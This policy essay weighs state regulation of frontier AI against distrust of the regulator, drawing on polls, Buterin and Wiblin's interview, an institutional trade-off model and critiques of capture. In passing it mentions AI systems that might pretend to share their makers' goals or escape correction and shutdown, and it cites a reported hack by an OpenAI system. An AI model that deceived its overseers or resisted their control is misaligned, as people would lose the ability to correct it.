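# Regulating Advanced AI When the Regulator Is Distrusted

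## Why people who fear AI may also fear its regulator

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can now write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies train these models on enormous quantities of text and other data. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Compute means both the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model and the chips that perform it. Much of AI policy concerns weights and compute because a government can guard a file or count the chips in a building far more easily than it can control an idea.

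State oversight is any legal power of a government to inspect, approve, restrict or stop the development or use of AI. Its advocates usually fear one of three dangers. Misuse means a person uses a capable model to do harm, for instance to break into a hospital's computers or help make a pathogen. Loss of human control means AI systems pursue aims nobody intended, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Private concentration of power means the heads of a few companies come to decide for everyone else, who cannot effectively resist or remove them.

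The dangers of AI are reasons to give officials new powers, which officials can abuse. Someone can consistently think that AI might kill everyone and that the agency set up to prevent this would itself be dangerous. *The Federalist 51*, an essay supporting the proposed US Constitution that a New York newspaper printed in February 1788, describes the underlying problem. Alexander Hamilton later claimed the essay, but the internal evidence points to James Madison. It says the difficulty in framing a government of men over men is that one must first "enable the government to control the governed" and then "oblige it to control itself" (National Constitution Center text). The second step would be unnecessary if angels governed. Madison considered elections the main control on government, but thought experience had shown that others were needed.

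People who fear both AI and the state need to address both dangers. Someone who rejects all oversight because the state is dangerous has not dealt with the risks of AI, and someone who designs a licensing agency on the assumption that decent people will run it has not dealt with the risk that the agency will abuse its power.

### Five fears that often pass for one

"I don't trust the government with this" can mean at least five things.

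One reason is that a state may use regulation to repress its citizens. Vitalik Buterin, the Russian-born programmer who created the Ethereum blockchain, described how Russia handles protests in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said the authorities let a protest go ahead, then use cameras and face recognition to work out who was there and who led it. Days or months later, they knock on those people's doors at two in the morning. If a rule made AI companies record who asks their models for what, a state like this would use those records for repression too.

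Punishment of critics is narrower, because the state uses an ordinary regulatory power against someone who has annoyed it and leaves most people alone. In September 1972 President Richard Nixon, angry at the *Washington Post*'s reporting on Watergate, told aides in a taped conversation that the paper would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months some of his associates were challenging the licences of its Florida stations. The company kept them after a long and expensive defence. Nobody had designed broadcast licensing for use against newspapers, but it was available for that purpose, as a licence to release AI models would be.

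Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry or faction it should control. In 2023 Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, said that OpenAI's calls for regulation always carried a qualifier, such as "artificial general intelligence" or models above some threshold, which left out everything the company was already selling. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) gives a more recent example. President Trump argued at a summit with technology companies, some weeks before the October survey, that AI companies should "self-regulate". Neither example proves capture, since OpenAI may sincerely have thought that future models were the dangerous ones, and a president can dislike regulation on principle. But both show how capture would start, with the regulated companies present when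 someone decides what the rules cover.

People may also fear that a regulator will be incompetent. In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent laboratories a faulty coronavirus test, while Food and Drug Administration rules kept most of them from using their own tests until February 29. The mistake and the rules unintentionally delayed testing by weeks at the start of the pandemic. Buterin also worried that a regulator could act too early, turn out to have raised a false alarm and convince "a whole bunch of people to hate you". He saw merit in the British government's 2024 approach, which was to build the skill to evaluate models first and leave heavy rules for later.

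The last fear is domination by a foreign government. Buterin said that many countries ban centralised American technology, partly because their governments want local versions to win so that they can do the spying, and partly because people are afraid of being spied on by the United States. An AI control system run from Washington would meet the same objection in almost every other country. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), a median of 37% of adults across 25 countries trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. Among Americans, only 13% trusted China.

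These fears are worth distinguishing because reducing one risk can increase another. Hiring engineers from AI companies makes an agency more competent but also easier for the industry to capture. Independence from the president makes an agency harder to use against critics, but it also makes the agency's failures harder for voters to correct. Incompetence, though harmful in other ways, makes a regulator less effective at political surveillance and repression.

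### A quarrel about AI, or about authority?

In late 2023 Buterin published an essay, *My techno-optimism*, that won praise both from people who wanted to speed AI up and from people who were frightened of it, though the two camps agreed on almost nothing else at the time. When Wiblin asked him in an interview why both had liked it, Buterin said he had taken seriously both the risk that AI kills everyone and the risk that it creates a totalitarian world government from which nobody can escape. Warnings about AI usually focus on the first risk, but many readers fear the second most.

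Wiblin had reached more or less the same theory. He said people were ostensibly arguing about technical matters, such as whether an AI system might pretend to share its makers' goals, but some of them feared centralised control above everything else and so hated any argument that seemed to lead towards it. Others, including himself, found centralisation worrying but perhaps an acceptable trade-off. The second group can call rogue AI a massive problem without inner conflict, because that conclusion doesn't threaten anything they care about more. He concluded that distrust of authority "might be the key underlying driver of the disagreement", even though hardly anyone was arguing about it openly.

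Buterin agreed, and warned against treating distrust as the quirk of a few American libertarians. Governments distrust one another much as citizens distrust governments, and he called this "a prime motivator for half of geopolitics". He suggested that many people might accept their own government as the world's AI authority, but if a dice roll were to give the job to a random major power, perhaps the United States, Russia or China, they would want limits on the authority set beforehand.

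Wiblin traced his level of trust to growing up in Australia in the 1990s and 2000s, under authorities who made stupid mistakes but were generally not malevolent. Buterin replied that he was "from Mother Russia", but added that very recent events also affect people's trust. Each side of the American culture war sees the other's every step as the beginning of fascism or communism.

The diagnosis is a conjecture, and neither Buterin nor Wiblin offered data for it. It also cannot be the full explanation, because support for controls depends on how likely catastrophe is, as Wiblin noted earlier in the conversation. If the chance of catastrophe from AI is one in 10,000, the case for drastic controls fails however much one trusts the state, while at one in two, almost any control looks worth having. Buterin put his own estimate at 8 or 9% and Wiblin at around 10%, which Wiblin called close to a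 "maximally inconvenient" number because it does not settle which controls are justified. Trust in authority probably matters most in this middle range.

Wiblin drew some hope from the theory. He ranked rogue AI first among his worries, with AI-enabled totalitarianism not far behind. If most people fear both and only rank them differently, they agree more than it seems from their arguments. He also said he felt "at a loss" for a policy that would help with safety and satisfy people who trust no authority. Buterin thought such people wanted bright lines, meaning some assurance that a power created for one purpose would not be used for others. Nuclear weapons had allowed this, with inspections that were intrusive but tightly confined to their subject. He could not say where the line would go for AI.

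### What the public wants, and whom it trusts

Opinion surveys allow a rough check on the theory, and their results are puzzling. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) both found that most Americans doubt their government will handle AI well. Yet most also want it to regulate AI more, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) describes a single survey that asked about both regulation and trust. For other countries, the best source is *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), whose survey covered 28,333 adults outside the United States, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI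 anxiety* (2025).

| Survey | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February 2026; 5,119 US adults | Confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively | 67% not too much or none |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Same | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% not too much or none |
| CBS News | 13–15 May 2026; 2,064 US adults | Will US government policy make sure AI is used in appropriate ways? | Two-thirds: certainly or probably not |
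| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026; 1,320 US adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | October 2026; 2,980 US adults | Is the government doing too little to regulate AI? | 76% yes |
| Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | Same | Trust in the national government, and in big technology companies, to do what is best for society on data centres | None at all: 59% for government, 71% for companies |
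| Poushter and colleagues | January–April 2025; 25 countries | Trust in one's own country to regulate the use of AI effectively | Median 55% trust, 32% do not |

A little arithmetic shows that these cannot be two separate publics. In the survey by Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 76% wanted more regulation of AI and 59% had no trust in the government over data centres. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, 35% of Americans belonged to both. (The trust question was about data centres only, so the figure for AI in general could differ.)

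People can consistently fear AI and distrust its regulator, because distrust does not have to mean fear of too much government. Most of the questions in the table are about whether regulation will be effective, or whether policy will ensure some outcome. A person who answers no may well fear a regulator that is slow, ignorant or friendly with the industry, and will then reasonably complain that it has done too little. The polls are therefore decent evidence that Americans worry about incompetence and capture, but they provide almost no evidence about whether Americans fear repression and the punishment of critics. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest. It found that in September 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own, but the question did not distinguish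 public officials from other people.

Which party distrusts the government more also depends on who is president. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, Gottfried and colleagues report. By February 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. The national total rose only from 62% to 67%. A Fox News poll of registered voters in January 2026 found that 63% lacked confidence, about the same as in its polls since 2023. Overall distrust therefore changes little while its partisan makeup shifts, and an agency that one party's supporters trust today should expect to lose their trust when the other party wins the presidency. Many people trust neither party. In September 2026, 39% of 2,140 adults said that neither could be trusted to do a good job on AI, while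 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, according to the AP-NORC Center's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

Among the public at large, people who fear AI also tend to doubt its regulator. Poushter and colleagues found that in 19 of the 25 countries surveyed, people more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece the gap was 35 percentage points. This contradicts Wiblin's theory that people who fear AI tend to trust authority and enthusiasts tend to distrust it, but he was describing people who argue about AI online, many of them in the technology industry, and he may well be right about them. His remark about Australia holds up, since about two-thirds or more of Australians trusted their country to regulate AI, against 89% of Indians and 22% of Greeks. Americans split, 44% to 47%. That question was about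 the country and the 2026 one was about the government, so the two figures do not measure a fall.

Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in which 54% gave the industry a great deal of responsibility for the problem, slightly more than the 51% who gave it to the federal government. When another Fox News poll asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the industry, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

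Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents a wider choice, letting them pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside both government and industry came first, with 48%. A new federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each, and 17% of respondents trusted nobody on the list. But experts outside government cannot stop a company from releasing a model unless a law gives them that power, and most of the public doubts the officials who would write that law and appoint the experts.

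## The trade-off between private harm and state abuse

Asking a government you distrust to regulate AI companies makes sense if leaving them alone would be worse. Advocates of state oversight think it would be, and most of their reasons do not depend on officials being wise or kind.

### The case for state oversight

An AI company collects the revenue from its models, but people who never dealt with the company can suffer the damage. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites an incident in which an OpenAI system carried out a sophisticated hack. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, reportedly defended itself with an open-weight model running on its own machines. Courts can make a company pay for damage afterwards, but only up to what the company owns. If a firm worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected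 damage is $100 billion, but the firm's expected loss is at most $1 billion, so it has reason to spend far too little on safety. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, adds that the worst harms AI companies warn of would be irreversible and that money could not make up for most of them. Someone therefore has to be able to act before a dangerous model reaches the public.

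Competition makes this worse by putting careful firms at a disadvantage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total risk depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. A law that binds every firm removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

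Thomas's conclusion that competition left Anthropic no choice goes further than the company's own account. According to the policy, the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) also attributed the change to tests that often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and to safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone. It reported some evidence of a race toward safety as well, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. Even so, outsiders cannot rely much on a promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes burdensome, and this one lasted less than two and a half years.

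OpenAI now makes similar complaints about racing. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, report the view that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one understands the stakes. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They also write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants companies to slow down together. Companies allowed to agree on safety could also agree on prices, which antitrust law exists to stop. A state can authorise agreements on safety while still forbidding agreements on prices.

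So far the Trump administration has preferred a voluntary accord. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

A state can also compel a company to open its files, whereas journalists and academics can only ask. Thomas lists what anyone judging a model's risk would need to know, including the training data, the training techniques and the results of safety tests. Companies keep much of this secret. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the public should not have to rely on companies choosing to disclose a model's dangerous behavior. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) traces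 the secrecy to markets that Congress never properly regulated, such as search engines, app stores and cloud computing, and calls for a new expert agency. But a legal right to see the files does not give officials the skill to understand them. Some of the knowledge exists only in employees' heads, and most researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, as Tech Policy Press points out.

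The companies are also centres of power, and voters cannot remove their chief executives as they can a government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who found it "somewhat awkward" to name AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalled the East India Company and the American Gilded Age, when companies captured the state or behaved like one, and worried that people could not safely entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), the former regulators Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer write that a handful of firms own the models, the cloud services that run them and much of the software in between, so other businesses can build only what these firms permit.

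These arguments show that private control does harm, but not that state control would do less. Tech Policy Press rejects a safety regime that depends on which chief executive is in charge, but says that federal review by intelligence officials, under the influence of the technology giants, would be no better. In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal to move power from companies to accountable governments, had already listed abuse by narrow political interests and capture by industry among the risks of doing so.

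### Disorder and dictatorship on one curve

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats the AI debate as a return of the old constitutional tension between liberty and power. Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues define that tension more exactly in *The New Comparative Economics* (2003), which divides the losses that institutions exist to control into two kinds. "Disorder" covers what people lose to other private parties, through theft, fraud, monopoly prices or dangerous products. "Dictatorship" covers what they lose to the state and its agents, and also what private interests take from them by using the state. It therefore includes regulatory capture, such as when regulators help established firms keep out rivals.

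A state with more power to control disorder also has more power to abuse. Djankov and colleagues draw this trade-off as a curve called the institutional possibility frontier, with losses from dictatorship on the horizontal axis and losses from disorder on the vertical axis. At each point on the curve, society cannot reduce disorder without accepting more dictatorship. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, because each addition to state power reduces disorder by less than the one before. Both axes use the same units, so the best arrangement is the point on the curve where the sum of the two losses is smallest.

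Moving along the curve means choosing among four ways to control business, each giving the state more power than the last. For AI, these would be market discipline (companies keep their safety promises to protect their reputations), private lawsuits (victims sue), regulation (an agency can block a release) and state ownership (the government runs the laboratory). The state can also combine them, for example by writing a rule and leaving injured people to enforce it in court. The rule makes it easier to prove a violation and harder to bribe a judge.

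The best point on this trade-off differs between countries and industries. Djankov and colleagues think the case for regulation is strongest where one private party is far more powerful than the other, and they interpret American history this way. Before 1900 people mostly took disputes with businesses to court. Then railways and giant firms began to injure workers, crush competitors and sometimes poison customers, and they could hire better lawyers than their victims or bribe the judge. Between 1887 and 1917 reformers created agencies to do what the courts no longer could. Firms also had reason to capture the new agencies, and some historians think large firms backed factory safety rules to burden smaller rivals. Djankov and colleagues still judge that the reforms left the country better off than in 1880. Their interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it, since they drew the trade-off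 curves to organise the history and did not estimate them from data.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the trade-off easier to see. They are an illustration and measure nothing about AI. Let c be the amount of state control, D the loss from private harm if there is no control at all, and a the loss from state abuse that each unit of control adds. The total loss is then

D/(1 + c) + a·c

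A small increase in control reduces private harm at the rate D/(1 + c)² and increases abuse at the rate a. The total is smallest when the two rates are equal, which gives c = √(D/a) − 1. (If a is larger than D, the best amount of control is none.)

| D (danger) | a (abuse per unit) | Best control c | Private harm | State abuse | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
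| 100 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| 400 | 4 | 9 | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| 400 | 1 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 39 |

The best level of control, c, falls as distrust of the state, a, rises. With the danger from AI, D, at 100, raising a from 1 to 4 cuts the best c from 9 to 4. Greater danger has the opposite effect, and with a still at 4, raising D to 400 brings the best c back up to 9. So someone who thinks that both AI and the state are four times as dangerous as their neighbour does should want the same amount of control as the neighbour, but expect four times the loss. We therefore can't infer much about how much regulation a person should support from their fear of AI alone.

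Checks on the regulator reduce both private harm and state abuse. With D at 400, cutting a from 4 to 1 reduces the total loss from 76 to 39. Abuse falls from 36 to 19 and private harm from 40 to 20. Private harm falls because people can safely give the state more power when that power is harder to abuse. Djankov and colleagues likewise argue that in real countries, wider state powers do less damage and more intervention is worthwhile where government is more effective and transparent and the press is freer. People who want a strong AI regulator thus have good reason to care about courts and auditors, even if they don't fear the state.

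Checks also make a regulator less effective, because one who must persuade a judge first will act more slowly and sometimes not at all. In this example, a check is worth having as long as it reduces abuse by a larger proportion than it reduces the regulator's effectiveness. If a check cuts abuse to a quarter but makes each unit of control half as effective, the total loss with D at 400 falls from 76 to about 55. If effectiveness also drops to a quarter, the loss stays at 76.

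### Why distrustful people ask for more regulation

People in low-trust countries want more regulation, which counts against the idea that distrust argues for less control. *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), by Aghion, Algan and colleagues, compared up to 57 countries using four rounds of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2003. The survey asked whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful in dealing with them. The paper measured regulation by the number of steps needed to open a business legally in 1999. Differences in distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries. After adjusting for income, education and population, a distrustful share of the population ten percentage points higher was associated with about 15% more steps. The link with rigid employment law was weaker, and the correlation disappeared among poor countries alone.

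Distrustful people also want more government control. About 92% of Russians and 60% of the French wanted the government to control wages by law, compared with less than half of people in the English-speaking and Nordic countries, where trust is higher. Within countries, people who distrusted companies were also more likely to want the government to take more responsibility for providing for people, while distrust of civil servants made no clear difference. In a 2006 survey of 28 formerly communist countries, people who distrusted their government were about three percentage points more likely to think that a planned economy might sometimes be better, and people who distrusted foreign companies were about eight points more likely. These effects are small, but they are the opposite of what we would see if distrust of officials simply made people want less government.

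Aghion and colleagues explain the puzzle with a simple model in which some people are "civic" and others are not. Uncivic people who start businesses harm everyone else, for instance by polluting, and uncivic officials take bribes. Officials come from the same population as business owners, so where business is dishonest, government is too. Suppose everybody is uncivic, and each business earns its owner between 0 and 1 units and does 2 units of harm. Without regulation, everyone opens a business, and society has a net loss of 1.5 units per person. With regulation, corrupt officials make the most money by demanding a bribe of 0.5, which only the more profitable half of businesses can afford. The other half stay closed, and the loss shrinks to about 0.6. A complete ban would bring the loss to zero, so citizens want more control even when they know officials are corrupt.

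Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not prove that distrust causes regulation. They also argue that regulation affects trust, and test this on the collapse of communism, which removed state control from societies with little trust. During the 1990s, distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 percentage points more in those societies than in the rich democracies. The corresponding rises in distrust of companies and of other people were too uncertain to be strong evidence, although Aghion and colleagues say the findings confirm all their predictions.

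The study and the worked example are consistent if distrust of officials, which raises a, is separated from distrust of companies, which raises D. In a low-trust country both are high, and people will want more control if D has risen by the larger proportion. This may well describe the Americans who want more AI regulation from a government they do not trust, since even more of them distrust the technology companies.

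But the worst that officials in the study can do is take bribes; they cannot jail critics or cancel elections. The study therefore explains why people might tolerate a corrupt or clumsy AI regulator, but it doesn't address whether they should accept one that could become tyrannical. Corruption might also be less useful in AI than in the study, because bribes keep out firms that cannot pay them, and the AI companies that can pay the most probably have the most dangerous models.

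### When a mistake is permanent

The curve and the worked example both assume that we can add the two kinds of loss. Doing so requires a value judgement as well as measurement, because we cannot determine from data alone how many wrongful arrests are as bad as one pandemic. Someone who thinks certain abuses are never acceptable will first set a limit on them, then ask how much safety is possible within that limit.

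Another assumption is that abuse grows smoothly with control. Some powers might instead bring a sudden jump, such as the ability to switch off every AI system except the government's own. Take D = 100 and a = 1, but suppose that abuse jumps by 50 once control reaches 8. Stopping just below 8 gives a total loss of 19.1, while going on to the old best point now gives 69, up from 19 without the jump. Slightly less control than the old best point adds almost nothing to the original loss, which supports the bright lines that Buterin hoped for. The case for them is weaker when the danger is greater. With D at 400, stopping just below 8 gives a loss of about 52, compared with 39 at the best point without the jump, so people who fear AI most would be giving up a good deal of safety to keep the line.

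More control can worsen both private harm and state abuse. Djankov and colleagues mention price controls, which let officials play favourites and lead to bribery and queues. A licensing rule so expensive that only two AI companies survived it could have a similar effect by giving both officials and the remaining companies more power.

The assumption that matters most for AI is that society can correct its mistakes. A government can tighten railway rules after an accident, or repeal them if they prove too strict. If AI killed everyone or nearly everyone, society could not correct the mistake, and D would have to include everything lost afterwards. Raising D from 100 to 10,000 while leaving a at 1 moves the best level of control from 9 to 99, which is close to total control of the technology. Many arguments for drastic AI controls have this form, explicitly or implicitly.

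But tyranny might be permanent too. Dictators have died or lost the loyalty of their soldiers and police. A ruler with automated surveillance and weapons would depend on far fewer people, and Amodei warns that powerful AI could enable "deeper and potentially permanent forms of autocratic repression". If *a* also rises a hundredfold, the best level of control falls back to 9, and the total loss is 1,900 instead of 19. So permanence supports more control only for someone who believes that catastrophe alone would be permanent, and less control only for someone who believes this of tyranny alone. But permanence does make good checks more valuable. A check that cuts *a* to a quarter of its size reduces the total loss by about 9 units in the ordinary case and by 925 when both outcomes are permanent.

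Small yearly risks of a permanent outcome also add up. If each year brings a 1% chance of either permanent outcome, the chance that one of them happens within 50 years is about 40%. At 0.1% a year, it is about 5%. A compromise that looks sensible for any single year could therefore be a bad one over decades, unless the yearly risk keeps falling. This is some reason to give the state strong powers for a short, dangerous period, provided that it gives them up afterwards.

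It is also a reason to prefer reversible steps. A regulator who blocks a model can allow it next month, although the public loses whatever good it would have done in the meantime. Nobody can recall published weights from the people who have copied them, which favours control. But officials who have a surveillance system or a switch over the country's chips may be able to use it to stop anyone from taking it away, which favours never giving them such tools.

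Amodei would give the government powers over AI in stages. In 2023 and 2024 he thought that companies should only have to disclose their safety procedures and tests, because nobody yet knew what the dangers would be, and a law written too early might impose useless requirements and miss the real risks. By June 2026 he wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a model over a short list of dangers, with protection against political favouritism. He would consider harsher measures if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material. He has an interest in the rules because he heads a company that the agency would regulate, but the approach appeals to people who fear the state, since the government gains each new power only when there is evidence that it is needed. This works only if the evidence arrives before the disaster, and Amodei himself thinks that policy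 is already at least a year behind the technology. A legislature could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance which evidence would trigger which power, and when that power would expire.

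## The arguments against state control, and the replies

Amodei's plan to add powers as evidence arrives works only if the government uses each power against the danger that justified it. Many critics think it won't, for several reasons. Some of these reasons apply to any AI regulator, but others apply only to a badly designed one, or apply equally to the companies.

### Capture and bad incentives

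In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually seeks out its own regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. If a rule costs 300 million people a dollar each and earns one company $300 million, the company will pay lobbyists to support it, and almost nobody will lobby against it because each person loses so little. Stigler wrote that industries want subsidies, barriers against new rivals, restrictions on substitute products and fixed prices from the state. For a large AI company, an expensive licence would keep out new rivals, and limits on open-weight models would restrict a substitute.

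A regulator can be captured without being bribed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who explained in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's service relies on the existing companies to provide it, and so comes to "identify the interest of the public with that of the existing companies". President Jimmy Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn found the board so thoroughly captured that he helped to dismantle it. Capture can therefore be reversed, but Congress did not deregulate the airlines until 1978, 40 years after it created the board.

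Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, applied similar reasoning to AI catastrophe in 2024. His argument is roughly this:

1. Governments respond to the next election, to rival states and to small, well-organised groups.
2. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm live abroad or in the future, so they have no vote in that election.
3. Governments want AI for weapons, propaganda and policing.
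4. A government with power over AI will therefore protect favoured groups and speed up its own dangerous projects, while doing little to prevent catastrophe.

Nuclear technology is his best example. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power until the industry stagnated, and meanwhile raced one another to build bombs. He also cites Sam Altman's appearance before the US Senate in May 2023, when Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

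Recent lobbying is harder to interpret. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* criticises OpenAI for wanting the state to supervise decisions that OpenAI thinks executives should not make "behind closed doors". So the industry is not united behind a single outcome. A company that fears catastrophe and one that wants to burden its rivals might also ask for the same law. Looking at who would bear the cost is more informative. A rule that covers only developers with very large training budgets burdens the firms best able to lobby, whereas a licence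 for every model burdens everybody else.

The best reply to Tabarrok is that companies also escape most of the harm from a catastrophe and don't answer to voters. He agrees that their incentives are far from perfect. His second premise also assumes that the danger is distant, like climate change in 2100, which will mostly harm people who cannot vote today. An AI catastrophe in the next ten years would kill today's voters, most of whom already want more regulation. The third premise is harder to answer, because rules for private companies don't restrain armies. But armies can buy what the companies make, so leaving the companies alone doesn't restrain armies either.

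Many supporters of regulation admit that it often goes wrong, and compare it to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it. The comparison is fair only if regulation makes a good outcome more likely, which Tabarrok doubts. His incentives argument counts about equally against leaving power with companies, so it cannot settle the matter by itself. Stigler's argument counts mainly against rules that keep out competitors, and it would also apply to a private regulator if the companies it regulated paid its fees.

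### Rules that miss the danger

Even a regulator that nobody has captured can make companies less safe. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, argues this through short stories. In one, Alice works on an AI company's safety team and suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities nobody has explored. The regulator doesn't object to these, because Congress wrote the rules before researchers invented the technique that worries her. It refuses to approve the model because it has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos and piercings. Alice's manager tells her to work only on the face recognition problem or lose her job.

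The story relies on three premises: researchers disagree about what would make AI safe, so legislators will probably pick the wrong tests; laws change more slowly than the technology; and safety staff have to spend their time on whatever the law requires. It follows that detailed rules will draw effort away from the worst dangers. In another story, a regulator set up to prevent extinction refuses computing power for a harmless study of how models work inside, yet approves requests from defence contractors, which know how to fill in its forms. One character says that such an agency follows procedures without pursuing any goal.

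1a3orn presents the stories as archetypes, not predictions. The stories don't show how often such things would happen, but there are precedents. Officials enforce the US National Environmental Policy Act with exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but don't cover many similar renewable ones. Tabarrok draws the same lesson from the Act, noting that the environmental movement of the 1970s was extraordinarily successful and that one of its main achievements now delays clean energy.

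Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little, and that badly aimed rules will usually just slow AI down. This answers complaints about delay well, but it doesn't answer Alice's story, where the company fixes the faces and then releases a model that has had less scrutiny than it would have without the law.

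A more direct reply is that a government can build expertise before it writes detailed rules. *Radical Optionality* argues that a technology this powerful will inevitably need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build, so the work can't wait until dangerous capabilities arrive. Inspectors can come first and detailed technical tests later, as in the British approach that Buterin liked. A law could also require companies to report the dangers their safety staff consider most serious, which would have brought Alice's worry to the regulator's attention. Without any law, her manager might still have told her to stop, perhaps because a competitor was about to release something. The objection is therefore stronger against fixed technical checklists than against oversight.

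1a3orn's story about development moving abroad is more extreme. After a hit film in which AI kills everyone, the United States shuts down its leading AI companies and bans connecting more than a handful of advanced chips. Researchers emigrate to India and Australia, work in China continues, and within one to four years the world is back where it started, except that the leading developers are in countries that care less about safety. The story is a strong argument against one country banning AI on its own, but a weak one against conditions on sale. A country can apply the same rules to every model sold there, wherever the developer trained it, so a company that wants American customers gains little by leaving. A foreign government building AI for its own use doesn't need those customers, and only an agreement between governments could restrain it.

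### Government ownership, competition and speech

A government could also buy the companies, or part of them. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in 2026 that the government own half of each large AI company. Senior Trump administration officials reportedly held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or taking part of the profits. Thierer responded in June by arguing against both full nationalisation and partial state ownership.

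Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which models and uses of AI will turn out best, so many firms have to try, fail and try again. A government that owns or directs the firms must choose between them, he says, and the firms will then work to please officials. He adds that officials with this much influence over a technology that produces information will use it against speech they dislike. He concludes that the state should not own AI companies or control them centrally, and that doing so would give up the country's main advantage over authoritarian rivals. In *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, likewise attributes America's success to "permissionless innovation". Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, object to any presumption that a new technology needs new government controls.

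Recent examples support Thierer's argument. Within a year, the Trump administration acquired shares or "golden shares", which carry extra powers, in about a dozen companies. It used its golden share in the partnership between Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel to stop an unprofitable plant in Illinois from closing. A government that can keep a steel plant open might also be able to make an AI company change what its model tells people about the president. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, has already threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and a talk-show host's comments about Trump.

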